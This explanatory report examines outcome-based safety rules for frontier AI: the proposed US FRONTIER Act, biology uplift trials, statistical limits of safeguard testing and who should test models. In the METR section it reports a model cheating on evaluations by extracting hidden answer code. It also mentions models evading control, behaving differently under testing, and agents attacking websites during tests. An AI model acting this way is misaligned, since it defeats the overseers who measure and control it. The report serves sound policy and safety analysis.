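# Outcome-based safety standards for frontier AI: who tests, and whether the tests stay enforceable after a model is modified or resold

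## What is an outcome-based safety standard, and how does it differ from other rules?

An outcome-based safety standard is a rule that sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. Scholars of regulation also call it a performance-based standard. Governments have long written such rules for factories, cars and medicine bottles, and in July 2026 members of the US Congress proposed one for frontier AI, the general-purpose models near the limit of current capability. Under their bill, the largest developers would choose their own precautions, and licensed outside assessors would judge whether the developers keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low.

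An outcome-based standard depends on someone being able to check the outcome. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions with a probe in the chimney, but no instrument can measure the chance that an AI model will help someone make a weapon, so a tester has to infer it from experiments. The model may also change after the tests, when the developer updates it, a customer retrains it for a new purpose, or another company builds it into a product and sells that product. Most of the difficulty in regulating frontier AI by outcome comes from weak tests or from later changes to the model.

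### Three kinds of rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A firm plans, acts, and produces outputs. These include the goods it sells and its effects on other people, such as smoke or workplace injuries.

A prescriptive rule governs the acting stage by specifying the equipment or steps to use, which is why Coglianese and Lazer call it technology-based. Suppose a law requires every coal-fired power station to fit a certain type of scrubber to its chimney. Enforcement is easy, since an inspector only has to check that the scrubber is there and running. But a station that switches to cleaner fuel gets no credit, and the law still requires the scrubber after engineers have found something better. An AI counterpart would be a statute requiring developers to encrypt their stored models in a specified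 way, or to remove specified categories of virology paper from the training data.

An outcome-based rule governs the output. For a power station, it would be a limit on emissions, the model case in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review. The station must keep its pollution below a set level, but may use a scrubber, cleaner fuel or anything else that works. An equivalent AI rule would require developers to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, by whatever mix of training, filtering and restricted access they prefer.

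Management-based rules apply at the planning stage. In 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to follow a scheme called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. Each plant charts its process from the moment food enters the building and lists what could go wrong at every step. It identifies the points, such as a cooking step, where it can remove or reduce a hazard. It then sets a limit for each point and decides how often to check and what to do when a check fails. It keeps records of all this for the department's inspectors. The plant sets the limits itself and does not need the department's approval before it starts. An AI law is likewise management-based if it requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework, which is a protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk from its models.

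Regulations often combine these kinds of rules. A meat plant with an adequate plan still breaks the rules if it ships contaminated meat, so it must meet both a planning requirement and an outcome requirement. The AI bill combines the two in the same way.

### When each kind works

According to Coglianese and Lazer, which kind of rule to choose depends on how similar the regulated firms are and how well the regulator can measure the output.

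A regulator who knows a good method can require it of every firm if the firms are alike. If they differ, a single method will be wasteful for some and useless for others, and the regulator does better to leave the method open. An emissions limit does that, but it can't be enforced unless someone can measure the emissions. When no one can, the remaining option is management-based regulation, which requires each firm to study its own hazards, commit to a plan and keep records that an outsider can read. Coglianese and Lazer therefore find this approach most useful where firms differ and their outputs are relatively hard to monitor.

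Meat inspectors traditionally relied on sight and smell, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff", which cannot detect microbes. Chemical safety is a closer parallel to AI. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators looked for new ways to prevent similar accidents. They could not judge a plant's safety by counting disasters if it had never had one. In 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted a rule that instead required firms to analyse what could go wrong when they handled dangerous chemicals, write procedures to reduce the risk and make sure that staff followed them. The rule applied to businesses as different as drug makers and public wastewater works.

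Frontier AI looks more like the chemical plant than the chimney. There are few developers, but they differ in ways that matter for safety, above all in whether they keep their models on their own computers or publish them for anyone to download. The desired outcome is the absence of a rare disaster, which a regulator can't track with a running measurement. Coglianese and Lazer's conditions therefore favor management-based regulation, at least until measurement improves. A legislature that adopts an outcome-based standard anyway is betting that testers can find a measurable proxy for the disaster and measure it well enough to justify failing a developer.

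### Why legislators want one for AI, and how thin the evidence is

The main attraction of an outcome-based standard is speed, because lawmakers don't have to amend it each time the engineering changes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the AI of two years earlier as a tool for simple research and image-making, and today's frontier models as systems that solve complex, multistep problems independently. If Congress had listed approved safeguards in a statute in 2024, the list would have been written for the older systems, and Congress, which moves incrementally, would have had to keep amending it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls the resulting bind an evidence dilemma: a government that acts early may entrench policies that do not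 work, but waiting leaves the public exposed.

A requirement that risk be acceptably low does not go out of date when training methods change. The tests for it do, and the bill would withdraw an assessor's licence if technology made its methods obsolete. An older argument for outcome-based standards, which applies as much to power stations as to AI, is that firms know their own processes better than officials do, and a firm free to choose its method will look for the cheapest one that meets the standard.

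Whether outcome-based rules deliver these benefits in practice is much less clear than their popularity suggests. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) observes that the reasons for preferring them remain largely theoretical and that little empirical research exists on their strengths and weaknesses. It argues that they can work badly and create problems of their own, especially where regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance, though it does not argue against using them.

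His examples in The Regulatory Review show how this happens even with products far simpler than an AI model. US regulators once required medicines to come in containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but adults also found the containers hard to open and many left them open, which raised the risk of poisoning. Early air bags passed a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, but they increased the danger for children and smaller adults. The manufacturers did not cheat in either case. The regulators had measured the wrong thing, or too little of it. His example of outright fraud is Volkswagen, which evaded US limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. He also doubts that flexible rules reduce conflict between regulators and industry, since businesses and environmental groups have both sued often over emissions standards.

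The most worrying of his pitfalls for AI is probably "teaching to the test", where a firm meets the letter of a standard in the way that suits it best, at the expense of the standard's purpose. A developer whose model must refuse a known set of questions about weapons has a strong incentive to train it on that set. A perfect score is then weak evidence of how the model handles other questions.

### The FRONTIER Act and its standard

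The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) is a bill that would write an outcome-based standard for AI into law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It grew out of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office.

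The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and its text is changing. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists only its introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. On 19 November, in a release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan summarized an updated version and promised the full text later. The best-known change concerns state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that the update would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. Trahan had not released the new text by then, so the July version was still the only complete one.

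H.R. 9925 will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judge that voters gave lawmakers a mandate to act on AI, but that it is still unclear what any legislation would look like. For now, the closest thing to a national regime is the accord that leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September, which AP describes as voluntary.

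The July text's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it when its precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The text sets no numerical limit on risk. Read literally, the definition would allow a very useful model to carry more risk than a less useful one.

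"Catastrophic risk" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives assistance that is not publicly available towards a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
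- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, from lawful federal government activity, and from combining the model with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

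Coglianese points out that outcome-based rules vary in how specific the required outcome is and how close it is to the regulator's real goal. An emissions limit is very specific, but it is only indirectly related to the public's main concern, health. The outcome required by the FRONTIER Act is almost identical to the goal of preventing catastrophe, but it is correspondingly vague, so most of the criteria for deciding whether a developer passes are left to regulation and the assessors.

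California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, is management-based. It mainly requires a developer to publish its own safety framework and follow it. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers describe the law as relying on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They see it as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and note that it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

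Suppose a developer's framework sets a lax threshold for dangerous capability, and the developer publishes the framework and follows it scrupulously. The developer has done the main thing that SB 53 requires, but it could still fail an outcome-based standard, because an assessor could conclude that the threshold itself leaves too much risk.

The FRONTIER Act combines both approaches. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would have to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an auditor each year to check its compliance. Only a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also be assessed against the outcome standard. The duties accumulate, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so the biggest firms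 would be judged on both whether they follow their framework and whether it is good enough.

### Weights, fine-tuning, access and safeguards

All of these rules apply to a frontier AI model, which differs from a chimney or a car in a few ways that matter for the rest of this report.

A model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The developer trains the model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and change it.

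The usual way to change a finished model is to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, perhaps a few thousand legal documents or examples of polite customer service. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

Developers let others use their models in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, and customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model by supplying examples, and the altered weights stay on the host's machines. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

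Safeguards are measures that keep people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Some are built into the weights during training, when the developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests, such as one for help in culturing a pathogen. Others operate outside the model. A filter may screen questions and answers for dangerous material, and the developer may check who its customers are, watch for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts. A developer that hosts its model can combine all of these safeguards and tighten them overnight if it finds a gap. Someone who downloads open weights gets a model trained to refuse, but can train it further and run it without any filter. The developer can publish a safer version later, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

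## How can a catastrophe that has not happened be turned into a test?

The disasters that the FRONTIER Act targets have not happened, so testers have no accident record to estimate their likelihood from. By contrast, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that drug regulators mostly know in advance what harm a new medicine might do. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have established ways to measure the damage and estimate its probability. Side effects also tend to occur often enough in trials for ordinary large-sample statistics to work. They argue that frontier AI fits this kind of regulation badly, partly because of deep uncertainty about what the harms would be.

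Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, US insurers must estimate losses from attacks that have never occurred. *Dark Speculation* (2025) cites this precedent and proposes a similar exercise for AI, in which people write down plausible catastrophes, analysts assign losses and probabilities to them, and the two groups repeat the process. A test built from these scenarios would cover only those that somebody thought of, and the paper concedes that nobody can list every relevant event in advance.

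### From harm to pass mark

To turn a catastrophe into a test, someone has to choose the harm to prevent, a scenario in which it happens, the capability the model would have to supply, the safeguard that should block it, a proxy that testers can measure in place of the harm, and a pass mark. Each choice rests on an assumption. The methods for making these choices are still new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for frontier AI as at an early stage compared with the mature practice of other safety-critical industries.

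The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm from a biological weapon made with a model's help, but only if the model contributes materially to that harm. Applying the definition therefore depends on a tester being able to tell the model's contribution from what the attacker would have managed anyway.

The next step is to choose a threat scenario. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes workshops in which experts look for new catastrophic outcomes and threat scenarios so that the developer can then design assessments for them. If the experts choose a scenario in which a person with almost no laboratory training tries to make a known virus from its genetic sequence, they are assuming that this is the attacker to worry about. A trained microbiologist might need less help and get more out of it, and a test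 designed around novices would not measure that.

The model matters in this scenario only if it supplies something the novice lacks. Testers usually assume that this is know-how, such as how to plan the work or find out why a step failed. If amateurs are instead stopped by a lack of money, materials or manual skill, an expert model adds much less danger than its knowledge suggests. Developers currently set capability thresholds and test against them, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes the related criticism that such analyses often leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and the exact path to the harm.

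The developer can then defend the model in one of two ways. It can claim that the model lacks the capability, in which case no safeguard is necessary. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and requires that the model fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning meant to help it succeed, and that it keep failing for as long as it is in use. Alternatively, the developer can concede that the model has the capability but claim that refusals, filters and account checks will keep the novice from using it. This argument assumes that the safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them, and that the weights stay on computers where the filters run.

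Testers can't run a real attack to see whether it works, so they need a proxy, such as a written virology exam, a planning exercise or a supervised laboratory trial. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through a cyberattack example, lists automated tests and experiments with human participants among the options, and warns that the human experiments are expensive and hard to design well. With any proxy, testers assume that someone who fails it would also fail to carry out the real attack.

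The last choice is the pass mark. An assessor might decide that the model must not more than double a novice's chance of success, but whether doubling is tolerable depends on facts that no test of the model can reveal, such as how many people will try. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates risk from how often people attempt a given route to harm, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much harm follows. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people a year try to make the virus and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding unaided. The yearly chance of a success is then about 1 in 1,000, and doubling each person's chance adds about another 1 in 1,000. If a hundred people try, the same doubling adds about 1 in 100.

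The FRONTIER Act would divide these choices among several parties. The developer would identify the risk thresholds in its own framework. The assessor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation (IVO), would propose its benchmarks, metrics and methods when it applies for a licence. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licence only after finding every element of that plan adequate.

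### A trial with laboratory novices

The best public evidence on the novice scenario is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Of these, 76 could use the internet but no AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants how to do the work or gave them a protocol. Three core tasks together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

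Four people with AI help completed all three (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a true doubling of the odds of success would have been statistically significant only about 36% of the time.

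Other results hint at a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and almost every intermediate step was reached by more of its members. Using an analysis devised afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was about 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35).

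Both best estimates are below the assessor's imaginary limit of a doubling, but both ranges extend above it. The model therefore passes if the assessor must prove that it more than doubles a novice's chances, but fails on the same data if the developer must prove that it does not. Whoever sets the pass mark has to specify who carries the burden of proof and how much uncertainty is acceptable, as well as a number.

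The choice of proxy matters at least as much. When the trial took place, AI models already outperformed experts on written benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. A tester relying on those benchmarks would have concluded that the models could supply expert know-how, but little of it seems to have carried over to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

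This does not make the laboratory result the right one to base regulation on. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But its participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could practise for months. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Developers have also replaced the mid-2025 models with much stronger ones, so the result is weak evidence about what a novice could do with late-2026 models.

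Developers run smaller trials of their own. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with help from either an early version of the new Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Participants did not know which model they had, and they did no laboratory work. The report acknowledges that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier, and concludes only that neither model gives material help to novices. Even that seems too strong, because a small trial with an outlier is poor evidence that an effect is absent.

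The two trials also use different baselines. Hong and colleagues compared AI with the internet, whereas the Beam trial compared one AI model with another to measure what releasing the new one would add. The second comparison can hide a gradual rise in risk. If each new model raises a novice's chances by a tenth over the last, every release looks harmless, but after ten releases the chances are about 2.6 times as high. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this. It has an exclusion for information available elsewhere, but other foundation models (the broad class of general-purpose AI that includes frontier models) do not count as sources. A developer therefore could not excuse its model's answers by pointing out that a rival's model gives them too.

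### One model, three scores

Tests without human participants are cheaper and easier to repeat, but someone still has to decide what counts as success. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, faced this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. This is a proxy for how much work an AI system could do on its own, including building better AI. The tests consist of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

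GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

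| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a drawback. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting numbers robust.

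Counting cheating as failure can make a test for dangerous capability more lenient, unlike an ordinary exam, because a model passes by scoring low. If a regulator had set the limit at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol's point estimates would have passed under METR's usual scoring rule and failed under the other two. A legal standard that specified the test and the limit but not the scoring rule would have let whoever scored the test decide the result.

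METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Its own measurement could not settle the question, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was reasonable expert judgement, and perhaps the best available, but it would be harder to defend in a dispute over whether a developer had broken the law.

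### How many clean trials are enough

Once a model has a dangerous capability, its safety depends on how often the safeguards fail. Testers can send it dangerous requests and count how many it answers. If they send *n* requests and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky.

If the model fails to refuse at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

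| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need roughly 470,000. Testers can use software to send that many requests, but they cannot run nearly that many trials with people. In Hong and colleagues' trial, even if none of the 77 novices with AI help had completed the core tasks, the upper bound on their success rate would still have been nearly 4%.

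The trials also have to be independent. If a tester writes 300 questions and has a computer reword each one a thousand times, the tester may learn little more from the 300,000 results than from the original 300. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a large service that received a million dangerous requests would fail about ten times.

A more serious problem is that the bound applies only if real requests and test requests are, in effect, drawn at random from the same pool. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary users who stumble on a gap, at least if the model does not behave differently when it recognises a test, but not for attackers, who look for the gap. Suppose 1 in 100,000 possible wordings gets past the safeguards. An attacker whose program tries 1,000 wordings a day at random would need about 100 days on average to find one, and an attacker who learns from near misses would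 probably need far fewer. Once someone finds a wording that works, they can reuse it and share it with others. For those people the failure rate might be close to 100%, even though the model passed 300,000 trials.

A better test than running more random trials is to pay skilled people to break the safeguards and record how much time and money they need. This gives the assessor a measure of how hard an attacker would find it. But that figure can fall suddenly if someone publishes a cheaper method, and it depends heavily on how good the hired attackers are.

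### Weighing benefit against risk

Even if a tester had a reliable probability of catastrophe, they would still need to know how high is too high. The FRONTIER Act's test requires benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk but gives no formula for comparing them. The natural way to apply the test is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and compare the result with the expected benefit.

Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the probability of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million and the model passes easily. At 1 in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and it fails. It breaks even at 1 in 100, where the expected loss is also $10 billion.

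The break-even probability is the benefit divided by the harm, so a developer can pass by making its model safer or by forecasting more benefit. For a trillion-dollar disaster, raising the forecast from $10 billion to $100 billion moves the break-even point from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, so a model with a 1 in 50 chance of causing the disaster now passes without being any safer. The bill does not specify whose forecast counts, how to value lives, or whether benefits to a company's customers can offset a danger to people who never use the product.

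The current evidence cannot support such fine distinctions. Quantitative risk models are meant to help, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues for models that assign a probability to every step between a capability and the harm, and that analysts can update as evidence comes in. But estimates of novices' success, the number of people who might try and the strength of the safeguards are all so uncertain that two competent assessors could easily reach estimates on opposite sides of 1 in 100, although the test can still classify extreme cases.

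Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the bill leaves AI companies to perform the cost-benefit analysis on releasing a high-risk model, though they have a "strong incentive to release risky AI systems". In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he credits the bill with letting the government halt a deployment, but thinks that leaving the initial decision with developers should not be taken lightly.

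The bill's supporters point to the outside review. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, says that IVOs would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are adequate, while the Commerce Department would license the IVOs and step in when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. King was making the general case for the bill, but his account can also serve as a reply to ARI. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, says that the bill holds companies and their verifiers to the same standard, since a verifier whose work does not hold up can lose its licence.

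This reply answers only part of the objection. An IVO would check the developer's judgement and send its report to the government and the company at the same time. But the bill lets the developer deploy a model without an IVO's approval. Reports would be due at least every six months, so a company could weigh a new model's benefits and risks itself, release it and receive the IVO's assessment afterwards. Fathom supports the bill but also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

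ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government set minimum safety standards and decide whether each developer's framework meets them. Private verifiers might eventually help check that developers follow their frameworks, but they would never decide whether a framework is good enough. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, also wants the government to do the reviewing. He argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace it, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances could matter a lot for biological weapons, because some of the evidence about who might attack, and how, is likely to be secret. Apart from any secret evidence, government reviewers would have to estimate the same probabilities from the same weak data as developers, but they would not have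 a product to sell.

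## Who does the testing, and what does the law require?

No US law in force in late 2026 requires a frontier developer to let anyone else test its models. Developers test their own models, and some also let outsiders test them on negotiated terms. King would add licensed private assessors, while ARI and Gottheimer want government reviewers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for any arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify an AI system. The term therefore covers testers with very different powers, from a small firm on a short contract to a government office with a legal right to demand access.

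### Five arrangements

The main arrangements differ in who picks the tester, who pays, who sees the result and who can stop a release.

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who sees the result | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests itself | Developer | Developer | Developer, plus whatever the law makes it disclose | Developer |
| The developer hires an outside tester | Developer | Usually the developer | Developer, and others if the contract or the law allows | Developer |
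| A licensed IVO assesses the developer (FRONTIER Act) | Developer, from the licensed bodies | Developer | Developer and government together; the public gets a redacted copy | Developer, or the Commerce Secretary in an emergency |
| A government body tests | Government | Usually taxpayers | Government and developer | Developer in the US and UK; also the European Commission in the EU |
| Outside assessors work inside the company | Developer, unless a law provides otherwise | Usually the developer | Depends on the agreement or law | Developer, unless a law provides otherwise |

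A developer that tests its own model has the best access but the least reason to look hard for problems. Its staff can examine the model during training, test it with the safeguards off, and repeat tests quickly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California assemblymember who wrote one of the state's new audit laws, compared self-testing to letting the industry grade its own homework, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* leaves testing to the developer, but requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

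A developer that hires an outside tester gets a second opinion but still controls nearly everything else about the testing. The contract determines how long the tester has, which version of the model it may use and what it may publish. Bauer-Kahan worries that evaluators depend on contracts with the companies they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

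A statute can limit what such a contract allows. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar a developer and its annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar the developer from making the auditor's fee depend on the findings. The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records. But the developer would still choose the auditor, and could restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises.

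A very large developer would choose its own IVO, but only from those the Commerce Department had licensed. The IVO would have to disclose in its report any material limit on its access. After receiving the report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix the problems. The IVO would then have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan was good enough, but it could never order the developer to do anything. The developer would send that opinion and a summary of the findings to the government within 30 days of getting the report.

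Government testers don't rely on developers for business, but in the US and UK they mostly need the developer's consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) develops methods for evaluating advanced models and compares American systems with foreign ones. King notes in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate. The UK AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release by agreement with their developers. The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's information is insufficient or to investigate a serious risk, and the European Commission can demand access to the model for the evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

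Assessors inside the company can see what happens before a model is ready for release. Jefferson Public Radio reports that in 2026, AI agents attacked business and government websites while developers were testing the agents' hacking abilities. An outsider who received the finished model could not have prevented those attacks. The heads of leading AI companies afterwards committed to evaluations by independent third parties.

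California's governor, Gavin Newsom, went further in an executive order on 18 September, asking experts to consider requiring frontier companies to embed an IVO in their labs for regular audits and evaluations, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Without such a law, a company can choose whom it admits and end the arrangement when it likes.

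### Regulatory markets

King traces the idea behind IVOs to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. They thought that legislatures and agencies lacked the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, but that an industry regulating itself would not answer to the public. Under their proposal, the government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators to devise ways of achieving it. Each firm covered by the law must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. The government supervises the private regulators and can withdraw the licence of one whose clients miss the outcome.

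Supporters hope that competition will produce better testing methods than an agency would. A private regulator with a faster or more accurate test can win clients from its rivals, and can pay the salaries that AI specialists command. King expects the FRONTIER Act to attract former engineers from the major AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from AI safety institutes. He also argues that no developer will want an IVO with a reputation for being slow or incompetent.

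But a developer might also prefer the IVO most likely to pass its models. Competition for clients would then reward leniency, and the government would have to counteract this by threatening to take away licences. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer had failed to make. Since the bill also shields licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, losing the licence is the main penalty they would face.

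The threat works only if the government can tell a lenient IVO from a strict one. If the harm were car accidents, it could compare their clients' records after a year or two, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the clients of a lenient IVO have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the clients of a strict one have a 1 in 1,000 chance. After five years, the lenient IVO has about a 95% chance of a clean record, against 99.5% for the strict one. A government that judged IVOs by counting catastrophes would therefore learn almost nothing about which ones were lenient before a catastrophe happened.

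Officials would have to check the tests themselves. The bill lets the Under Secretary order another assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, but someone in government would have to know which findings looked doubtful and whether the second assessment was any better. Private regulators were originally proposed because government has too little of this expertise, but a regulatory market for rare disasters would still need much of it.

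The market might also be very small. If six developers qualified as very large and three IVOs split them equally, each IVO would have two clients and would lose half its business if one left. The bill's drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to entry.

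### Private verifiers or government examiners

Fathom has helped turn this theory into legislation. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the California bill on IVOs. Fathom argues that a legislature should set one public standard and let competing verifiers improve their methods, instead of trying to write perfect rules. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from frontier labs or other corporations.

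This is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, but a weaker one against government testing, because an agency can also change its methods without waiting for the legislature. Private bodies would have an advantage mainly if they could hire better people or work faster. That is plausible given what AI companies pay, but nobody has yet tested it by running a licensed IVO market for frontier AI.

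The case for direct government examination rests on incentives and access. A government examiner has no contract to renew. It has the clearances that Gottheimer mentioned and can work closely with the officials who have the power to act on its findings. Taxpayers don't have to fund the examinations, either. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for example, examines national banks itself and charges them fees that fund its work.

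If one government agency does all the testing, a mistake in its method affects every developer, whereas competing verifiers might notice each other's errors. An agency's priorities can also change with the administration. President Trump has rejected calls for new AI safety regulations, according to Random Lengths News. An agency under him might not test aggressively even if Congress gave it the power.

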